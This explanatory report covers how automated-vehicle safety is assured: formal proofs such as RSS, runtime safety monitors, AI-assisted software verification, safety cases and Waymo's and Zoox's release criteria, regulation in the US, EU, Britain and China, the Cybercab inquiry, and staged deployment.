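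| Situation | Gap needed |
|---|---|
| The example above | 40 m |
| The front car can brake at 10 m/s² instead of 8 | 45 m |
| The front car is going 15 m/s, but perception reports 20 | 51 m |
| The front car stops dead, for instance by hitting a parked truck | 65 m |
| The rear car can be relied on to brake at 6 m/s² instead of 4 | 22 m |

A car that keeps a gap of 40 meters is therefore not provably safe in three of these situations. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that the proof fails if the front car brakes harder than assumed. Assuming the worst would make the car treat every vehicle ahead as stationary, which would disrupt traffic. They want regulators to choose reasonable values, which could differ for wet or icy roads. The car would then have to know how slippery the road is.

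A more serious objection is that RSS relies on the car's full perception software. If the car doesn't detect the vehicle ahead, it can't calculate the gap between them. For this reason, Jackson and colleagues think RSS is unlikely to be verifiable as a complete system.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues would deal with this by having at least two independent sensing systems detect every object. If two systems each fail once in 100,000 hours, both would fail in the same hour only once in 10 billion hours, and a developer could check each one with a manageable amount of data. But this calculation assumes that the systems fail independently. If even one failure in a thousand has a cause that affects both, such as dense fog, they would fail together once in 100 million hours, ten times as often as the goal of once in a billion hours.

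A rule based on responsibility can also miss some harm that matters to the public. If a child runs out faster than the rules assume and is hit, the car would not be responsible under the model, even if driving more slowly would have prevented the crash. None of the five rules would require a car to wait for a stopped school bus when no one is in the car's path.

Other proofs about planners use reachability analysis, which calculates every position a vehicle could occupy at each future moment. A car at 20 meters per second that can brake at 8 m/s² or accelerate at 2 m/s² will be between 16 and 21 meters ahead after one second, and between 24 and 44 meters ahead after two. A planned path is safe if it avoids every position that other vehicles could occupy at each moment. Because the range of these positions grows quickly, a planner that plans far ahead may find no provably safe path, even on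 an ordinary road.

*Formal Certification Methods for Automated Vehicle Safety Assessment* (Zhao, Yurtsever and colleagues, 2022) compares formal methods with simulation and road tests. It rates formal methods best for covering many scenarios and for the cost of rechecking a system after an update, but worst for the realism of their models. These ratings are judgments rather than measurements. They fit the RSS example, in which the proof covers every sequence of braking and acceleration within its limits but doesn't cover a front car that hits a truck.

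### Small monitors for complex planners

Proving that a learned planner always follows RSS would be difficult. Engineers can instead place a small program between the planner and the brakes to check every proposed action and replace unsafe ones. Then only that program and the parts it depends on need a proof.

Aircraft already use this design. According to Jackson and colleagues, the Boeing 777 has a complex main controller and a second controller, based on the control laws of the older 747, that keeps the aircraft within the limits of the simpler design. The Simplex architecture generalizes this idea. A conservative controller takes over when the system reaches the edge of its recovery region, the states from which that controller can still keep it safe. In the following-distance example, this region would include every state in which the gap is at least the RSS distance.

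Monitoring a car is difficult because the monitor also needs the locations of obstacles. If it gets them from the main perception system, that system's mistakes affect the monitor too. Jackson and colleagues argue that a monitor with its own perception can't simultaneously be simple enough to verify, avoid unnecessary interventions, and prevent collisions in a wide range of conditions.

Falling snow can make a simple lidar monitor unreliable. Snowflakes reflect some of the laser pulses, so a monitor that braked whenever 10 percent of the pulses came back early might brake on an empty road. It could still miss a motorcycle that blocked less than 10 percent of the view. Raising the threshold to 90 percent would prevent most false alarms but let the car hit larger obstacles. A program that could tell snowflakes from motorcycles would probably be too complex to verify.

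Jackson and colleagues propose a design called certified control, which leaves the hard part to the main system. Before each action, the main system must send the monitor a certificate containing the proposed action and sensor readings that show it is safe. To drive straight ahead in snow, for example, it might select lidar pulses that passed between the snowflakes and traveled the required distance. The monitor only has to check that the selected pulses cover the whole path densely enough to rule out an obstacle above a certain size. The sensor digitally signs each reading, so the main system can choose readings but can't fabricate them.

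The main system can use any neural network to choose the readings, because a bad choice should only lead the monitor to reject the certificate. Jackson and colleagues built a version for a race car and formally verified the lidar check.

This design avoids part of the specification gap. It requires that the path contain no solid object above a certain size, which engineers can express in lidar distances without having to define a pedestrian. However, the monitor can't distinguish a child from a drifting plastic bag, so it may stop the car for both.

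A certificate of a clear path also describes only the present. If a pedestrian is hidden behind a van, every laser pulse along the lane can still travel the full distance, so the monitor will approve the car's speed. To prevent this, the certificate would have to include a rule about hidden areas and an assumption about how fast someone might come out of them. The proof also assumes that the sensors and brakes work correctly.

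### Cheaper proofs for ordinary code

Until recently, even a small monitor took a lot of work to verify. Jackson and colleagues give the example of seL4, the verified core of an operating system. It has about 10,000 lines of code, but its proof took about 200,000 handwritten lines and 25 to 30 person-years. Anthropic puts the effort at 20 person-years.

Such proofs now take much less work because of AI. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how its Claude model proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries in a project with the company Theorem. The proofs total 180 million lines, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source* (2026). That is 900 times the length of the seL4 proof, although machine-written and handwritten lines aren't directly comparable.

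The project turned fuzz tests, which feed a program large numbers of varied inputs to see whether it crashes, into formal requirements. Claude then proved that the programs would meet these requirements for every input up to a set size. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs cover only 239 entry points into the libraries, inputs under 64 megabytes, and a model of one type of processor running Linux.

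"No crash" here means that the program doesn't stop unexpectedly or misuse memory. A planner with such a proof could still steer a car into a wall. According to OpenNET's Russian news report *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), Claude also proved a stronger kind of property, showing that the Linux version of zlib, a data compression program, follows its published standard.

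Many parts of an autonomous car's code could benefit from proof, including the operating system, the software that passes messages between components, the brake controller, an RSS distance check and a certificate monitor. Engineers can write down what each of these should do. If proofs took little effort, a developer that updates its software every week could verify these parts again after each update.

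Making proofs easier to produce helps much less with the learned components. Claude might prove that a program multiplies a network's parameters correctly and never misuses memory, but not that those parameters detect pedestrians, because no written standard defines a pedestrian the way one defines zlib's data format. Even for the RSS check, a proof can show that the code keeps the right gap behind a car that brakes at up to 8 m/s², but engineers still need measurements from real traffic to know how often a car will brake harder.

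## Safety cases and what regulators ask for

A safety case is a developer's argument, with supporting evidence, that its car is safe enough to launch. The developer has to explain how separate pieces of evidence, such as a proof that the car keeps a safe gap, a track test of its brakes and an audit of its pedestrian images, together support that conclusion. Waymo's *A Blueprint for AV Safety* defines a safety case as a formal explanation of how a company determines that its system can drive on public roads without a human. The explanation covers the system, the methods used to develop it, the metrics and the test results.

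### One small argument

Suppose a developer wants to show that its car can cope with the pedestrian behind the van. The argument might look like this:

- **Top claim:** On city streets by day, the car stops in time for anyone who steps out from behind a parked van at least 6 meters ahead.
- **Subclaim 1:** The car passes parked vans at no more than 15 miles per hour. The evidence is 5,000 simulated passes and the speed logs from supervised driving.
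- **Subclaim 2:** It starts to brake within 0.3 seconds of the person coming into view. The evidence is a set of detection scores on audited images, plus timing measurements.
- **Subclaim 3:** From 15 miles per hour, the brakes stop it within 3.5 meters. The evidence is 200 stops on a test track.

The car covers 2 meters before it brakes and up to 3.5 meters while braking, so it stops with at least half a meter to spare, a conclusion that requires more than one piece of evidence.

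But the test track was dry, and "by day" includes rainy days. If the brakes slow the car by only 4 m/s² on a wet road, it needs 7.6 meters to stop and hits the pedestrian at about 8 miles per hour. The measurements in the safety case are still correct, but the argument fails because nobody wrote down the assumption that the road is dry. Once someone does, the developer can limit the claim to dry roads, repeat the brake tests on wet roads, or have the car pass vans at 13 miles per hour when it rains.

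The top claim holds only if all three subclaims are true, so a developer who is 95 percent sure of each may be only 85 percent sure of the top claim. A second, independent line of evidence for the weakest subclaim would help more than another thousand simulated passes.

### What the main standards add

ISO 26262 covers faults, such as a broken wire or a programming error. Engineers list the hazards a fault could cause and rate each by how severe the harm would be, how often the car is in a situation where the hazard could cause harm, and how easily a driver could keep control. The rating determines how rigorous the design and testing must be. In a driverless car, nobody on board can take control, so the last factor does little to lower the rating.

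A car can also be dangerous when nothing is broken. Uber's software in Tempe was working as designed when it discarded the pedestrian's earlier positions. ISO 21448, known as SOTIF ("safety of the intended functionality"), covers such hazards and divides scenarios into four groups.

| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | An adult uses a crosswalk in daylight, and tests show that the car stops | Low sun on a wet road hides a pale coat, and engineers have reproduced the failure |
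| **Unknown** | Nobody has tested the situation, but the car would handle it | Nobody has tested the situation, and the car would fail |

The developer's job is to fix the known unsafe scenarios and to search for the unknown ones. Waymo's school-bus fault was unknown and unsafe until September 2025, then known and unsafe until the company had a fix that worked. The scheme organizes the search well, but it can't measure how many unknown unsafe scenarios remain.

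Mudunuri, Almasri and Fan (2026), in *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083*, argue that these two standards are insufficient for Levels 3 to 5. UL 4600 adds the safety case, with structured claims about the vehicle, the infrastructure it relies on, and the company's tools, processes and safety culture. ISO/TS 5083 adds guidance on designing, verifying and validating an automated driving system, including risk criteria and monitoring after launch. For learned components, developers can also use ISO/PAS 8800 and the AMLAS method. None of these documents sets a maximum crash rate, so a developer that follows all of them still has to choose its own.

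### Waymo's twelve criteria

Waymo has given the most detailed public account of a release decision. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle et al., 2025) lists twelve criteria that the company applies to each candidate release.

| Criterion | What Waymo examines |
|---|---|
| System safety | Whether engineers have analyzed the hazards and reduced those above the risk target |
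| Cybersecurity | How feasible an attack is and how much harm it could do |
| Verification and validation | Which requirements the release passes, and the risk from those it doesn't |
| Collision avoidance testing | How it handles conflicts that other road users start, compared with a model human |
| Predicted collision risk | Expected collisions per million miles at each severity, against a human benchmark |
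| Impeded progress | How often it stops improperly, drives too slowly or gets stranded |
| Rules of the road | Scores in test scenarios, and violations per mile or successes per encounter |
| Vulnerable road users | Behavior near pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists |
| High severity | Performance in scenarios likely to injure someone badly, and how fast new ones turn up |
| Conservative severity estimates | The worst plausible result of each software bug |
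| Risk management | Remaining risks above "very low," with deadlines for resolving them |
| Field safety | Whether monitoring can catch new problems and suspend the service |

For one criterion, collision avoidance, Waymo's engineers run the candidate software through simulated scenarios chosen for its operational design domain (ODD), the conditions it is designed to drive in, and record collisions and serious injuries, according to *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022). They compare the results with a model of a driver who is unimpaired and always watching the conflict, which is a stricter benchmark than the average human driver. But Waymo grades scenarios in groups, so a better result in one scenario can offset a worse result in another.

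Three levels of staff take part in the release decision. Each method has an owner, who proposes targets and reports on the release. A steering committee of senior leaders reviews the reports and drafts a recommendation. A Safety Board approves the targets beforehand and later approves or rejects the release. No criterion formally outranks the others, and the board doesn't add them up into one number. Favarò and colleagues consider a full numerical total of the risks impossible for now, so the final step is a judgment. They report that a single event has blocked a whole deployment.

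Waymo doesn't disclose the targets, arguing that industry and regulators must first agree on which measurements to use. The paper also contains no results for any release, so an outsider can learn what the board looks at but can't tell whether a release passed narrowly or easily, or whether the targets were sensible.

Waymo released the software with the school-bus fault in August 2025, a few months after publishing the criteria, and the release presumably went through this review. The rules-of-the-road criterion allows success to be measured per encounter, which is the right measure for stopped school buses. Either nobody had made that encounter a priority or the tests ended too early to show the car moving off. Waymo didn't catch the fault in time during the gradual rollout either, because most of the fleet already had the new software when its monitoring flagged an early case.

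### Zoox's single estimate

Zoox published its framework in 2026, and CleanTechnica's *The Zoox Safety Case Framework* reproduces the company's account. Zoox attempts to calculate a total risk, which Waymo considers infeasible. It combines the risks from the driving software, the vehicle's hardware and the people who run the service to estimate how many miles the service will cover per collision, per injury and per death. The estimate must meet the company's targets before any safety-relevant change to the software, hardware or human operations. Zoox then road-tests the software with human drivers on board before clearing it for driverless use.

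A strength of the estimate is that it includes mistakes by remote staff, such as the wrong answer that led a Waymo to pass a school bus in Austin.

A single number is easier to compare with a target than twelve judgments, but it can hide how little is known about its parts. Zoox calculates its number by searching simulated scenarios for likely collisions and weighting the results by how often its fleet meets each situation. As with importance sampling, the estimate can omit an entire type of crash without looking uncertain. This matters most for estimates of deaths, which road tests can't check before launch. Zoox acknowledges that the metric doesn't adequately cover rare situations and adds a separate set of collision avoidance tests, in which the car must do at least as well as a normal human driver.

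Zoox describes its target as "significantly safer" than human drivers and gives no figure. In this respect, the two companies disclose equally little.

### Who checks the argument

The developer writes the safety case, chooses the evidence for its claims, and wants to launch. Even honest engineers in that position tend to look for supporting evidence and stop when they find it.

Vision-language-action (VLA) models, used in some newer driving systems, take in camera images and written or spoken instructions, and produce driving actions and explanations. A passenger might tell such a car to reverse when someone is standing behind it. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) therefore presents two reusable arguments, one for showing that a car rejects dangerous instructions and one for showing that it accepts safe ones. The paper applies them to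 SimLingo, a research system, in nine situations such as overtaking, reversing and crossing an intersection.

The second argument is needed because a car that refused every instruction would pass the first. Whether an instruction is dangerous depends on the scene, so someone has to label each combination of instruction and scene correctly. The SimLingo case applies only inside the CARLA simulator, with a camera as the only sensor, so it can't be used to justify driving on a real street. Yu and colleagues state both conditions, which a good safety case should include.

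The procedure is to search the system's documents for suitable evidence for each of the lowest-level claims in the safety case. It includes a general step for refining the case, but no separate step to look for evidence that a claim is false. An assessor could add one by asking, for every claim, what result would have led the developer to withdraw it.

Waymo separates roles to counter confirmation bias. One team writes the safety case, the specialists who own each method check that it describes their work correctly, and another reviewer looks for bias. The reviewers can catch a weak argument, but they all work for Waymo, as do the people who want to launch, and outsiders can't see their objections.

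Outside assessment is less developed. *Agile Safety Case Assessments for Autonomous Vehicle Fleets* (Wagner, 2026) presents a three-stage method for tracing a developer's arguments to safety cases that other experts have already reviewed, then judging the quality of the evidence. Wagner has applied it to several developers while they were still building their systems, when gaps are cheapest to fix. Comparison with a reviewed case should expose a missing argument, such as one about remote assistance, but is less likely to expose a hazard that the reviewed case also omits.

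Another response is to keep testing the claims after launch. UL 4600 calls for safety performance indicators, measurements tied to particular claims. Suppose a safety case includes the claim that the cars illegally pass fewer than one in 10,000 stopped school buses, and the fleet encounters 5,000 a week. If the claim is true, three violations in one week should happen less than 2 percent of the time, so three violations are a strong sign that it is false. Indicators like this can show within days that a claim about common events is false. They are of little use for testing claims about deaths, which are rare, and they provide evidence only once the cars are driving among the public.

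### No agreed threshold

Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* acknowledges that the industry has no consensus on how to determine whether a vehicle is ready to deploy. *Risk Management Core* (2023) points out that some risk always remains, even if the car behaves exactly as its designers specified. "Absence of unreasonable risk" therefore still needs a threshold.

*Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) describes two rules. Under a positive risk balance, the car must cause fewer injuries and deaths than a modern car with a human driver. Under GAMAB, named for its French initials, a new system must be at least as good overall as existing systems. The choice of rule could decide whether a newcomer may launch. A robotaxi with half the human injury rate would satisfy the first rule but fail the second if "existing systems" includes Waymo's taxis, which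 have about a fifth of the human rate by the company's own count.

*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) turns the positive risk balance into a formula:

k × (system's injury rate) < human injury rate

The car must meet this requirement at each level of injury, and k sets the safety margin. With k = 2 and Waymo's human benchmark of 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, the limit would be just under 1.9. Requiring a pass at every level prevents a developer from offsetting extra deaths with fewer minor injuries. The framework excludes collisions that other road users cause and the system can't prevent. The comparison therefore favors the car unless the human rate also excludes these collisions.

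### What the law requires before launch

Governments differ most in whether anyone outside the company has to approve the car.

| | Who approves the car before launch | What the developer has to show |
|---|---|---|
| United States, federal | Nobody; the manufacturer certifies it | That the vehicle meets equipment and crash standards, none of which covers how an ADS drives |
| California | The motor vehicle department, and a separate commission for paid rides | Enough to earn separate permits for testing with a driver, testing without one, and public use |
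| UN Regulation No. 157 (automated lane keeping) | A national approval authority | Passing tests and an audit, with human driving as the baseline |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 (fully automated vehicles) | A national approval authority | Absence of unreasonable risk in the car's ODD, with tests and an audit of the company's safety management |
| Britain, Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | The government | Safety at least equal to that of careful and competent human drivers |
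| China | City governments, and national ministries for a pilot program begun in 2023 | Enough to move from road tests to demonstrations and then commercial service |

The EU and UN rules both define safety as the absence of unreasonable risk, but only the EU rule ties the acceptance criteria to the particular operational design domain (ODD), according to *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (2025). The EU regulation also suggests a criterion of one death per 10 million hours of operation, though a manufacturer may justify another measure. At 25 miles per hour, that is one death per 250 million miles, which is nearly three times stricter than the 2013 rate for human drivers in the US. Demonstrating this rate on the road with 95 percent confidence would take 30 million hours without a death. As adopted in 2022, the EU rules allowed 1,500 cars of each type a year. Driving day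 and night, that many cars would need more than two years to complete those hours, so the approval authority has to rely on the safety case.

Two of these systems were still unfinished in 2026. In January, a UN working party approved a draft regulation for automated driving in general, based on a safety case, an audit of the company and monitoring in service. A vote on the draft was planned for June. Britain's government planned to allow pilot services from spring 2026 and to put the whole Act into effect in the second half of 2027.

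In the United States, Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reports that NHTSA intends to define "behavioral competencies" for autonomous vehicles, and tests to measure them, before President Trump's term ends. The US Department of Transportation's *Trump’s Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Unveils New National AV Strategy* says the government's September strategy promises the first safety standards of this kind. NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, wants objective standards that let a manufacturer know with certainty whether its vehicle complies. This approach suits braking distances better than judgments such as how slowly a vehicle should pass a school.

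The SELF DRIVE Act, a bill proposed in Congress, would go further by requiring manufacturers to produce a safety case and creating a national repository of crash and mileage data, according to PolicySoup's *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026*. Sidley's *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles* calls it potentially the first federal statute dedicated to autonomous vehicle safety. The bill would also override state laws on these vehicles and allow cars without manual controls, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill to Let More Autonomous Vehicles Hit Roads* (2026).

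A House subcommittee sent the bill to the full committee by 12 votes to 11 on February 10 (Bill Sponsor, *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026*). Amid disputes over state powers and data, Representative Debbie Dingell withdrew her sponsorship and voted against it (Smart Cities Dive, 2026). Farrah (*Testimony of Jeff Farrah*, 2026), speaking for the industry, argued that the lack of a federal framework holds US companies back. Brooks (2026), testifying for the Center for Auto Safety, objected to the bill's broad claim of federal authority. If the bill passed with a weak safety-case requirement, California could lose the power to demand more.

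A separate highway bill includes the first federal framework for autonomous trucks and other commercial vehicles. Its House committee passed it 62 to 2 in May, but Holland & Knight (2026) cautioned that agreement on wider legislation remained uncertain. In July, Ogozalek (2026) reported in *Graves* that the full House wouldn't take up the highway bill until after its August recess.

### The Cybercab inquiry

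Tesla put a small number of Cybercabs into commercial service in Austin on September 3, 2026. The car has no permanently attached steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. Tesla certified that the car met every applicable federal standard, and NHTSA opened an audit query the same day, covering an estimated 1,000 vehicles. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) states that the agency will examine how far Tesla relied on its own judgment that some standards don't apply to the car.

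Under NHTSA's system, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and the agency investigates when one appears not to comply. Zoox instead petitioned for an exemption for its vehicle, which the agency granted in July (Stan, 2026, *Tesla self-certified the Cybercab. NHTSA is now investigating*). An exemption limits production (Axios, 2026, *Tesla's Cybercab triggers regulatory game of chicken*), and Tesla wants to build millions of Cybercabs.

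NHTSA sent Tesla 21 requests to answer under oath. One concerns a rule that a foot control must operate the brakes. *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the agency also asked about mirrors, turn signals and whether Tesla had used temporary controls to certify the Cybercab. Tesla answered by the extended deadline of October 30, but its public response was a single sentence: "The entirety of this file is confidential business information."

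Tesla may have a good legal answer to the audit, and NHTSA itself has proposed dropping the brake-pedal requirement for driverless vehicles. But the audit concerns equipment, such as the missing brake pedal, so neither outcome would show whether the Cybercab can detect a pedestrian. Federal law did not require Tesla to submit a safety case before the first Cybercab carried a passenger.

### Staged release

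Companies and some regulators respond to the shortage of evidence by limiting early deployment. Waymo's Safety Board can limit the total miles a release may drive, divide them among cities, exclude conditions such as dense fog, and install the software on part of the fleet first. This fits Koopman and Wagner's "positive trust balance," which allows some uncertainty at launch as long as there is close monitoring.

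A small first stage works well for common kinds of harm. Suppose a new fleet is five times as dangerous as human drivers, but nobody knows it yet. By Waymo's benchmark, it would have about four injury crashes in its first 200,000 miles. A fleet with the human crash rate would reach that count less than 1 percent of the time. The company could stop there, with roughly a 1 percent chance that someone had already died. Without the first-stage limit, the fleet might have driven millions of miles before anyone analyzed the record.

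A small trial deployment reveals much less about rare failures than about common ones. Cruise's estimate of how rare the crash in which its car dragged a pedestrian was implies that a million-mile trial would have had at most a 10 percent chance of including a similar one. After a trial with no failures, the company expands, and the rare failures then occur in the larger fleet on public streets.

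Some failures appear only in large fleets. DiFeliciantonio (2026), in *San Francisco is taking its Waymo worries to Washington*, describes public concern about July 4 traffic jams and malfunctions during a power outage. Maxwell (2026), in *San Mateo Congressman Introduces Federal Bill Regulating Robotaxis During Emergencies*, lists delays to emergency crews as another concern. The bill, called the AV Emergency Response Coordination Act in ABC7 San Francisco's *New federal bill introduced by Bay Area lawmaker targets robotaxis* (2026), would set national standards for encounters between robotaxis and emergency crews. A trial with 20 cars can't show what happens when hundreds stop at once, so each increase in fleet size is partly a new test.

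The public also does some of the monitoring. In October 2026, NHTSA began reviewing a petition that alleges Tesla's robotaxis speed in active school zones. The petitioner's evidence was three links to video footage, according to NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026). The agency hasn't decided whether to grant the petition. If the allegation is true, a staged test with a school-zone sign could have exposed the fault before the cars drove near children.

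Staged release tests the vehicles partly on the public, including people who never chose to ride. It can still be justified if the company has already done the tests that don't need the public and if the limits on the release are enforced. Waymo sets its targets before each review but keeps them private, so a city can't tell when a fleet has missed one. A regulator could require a stopping rule in advance, such as a pause after four injury crashes in 200,000 miles, along with the mileage reports needed to enforce it.
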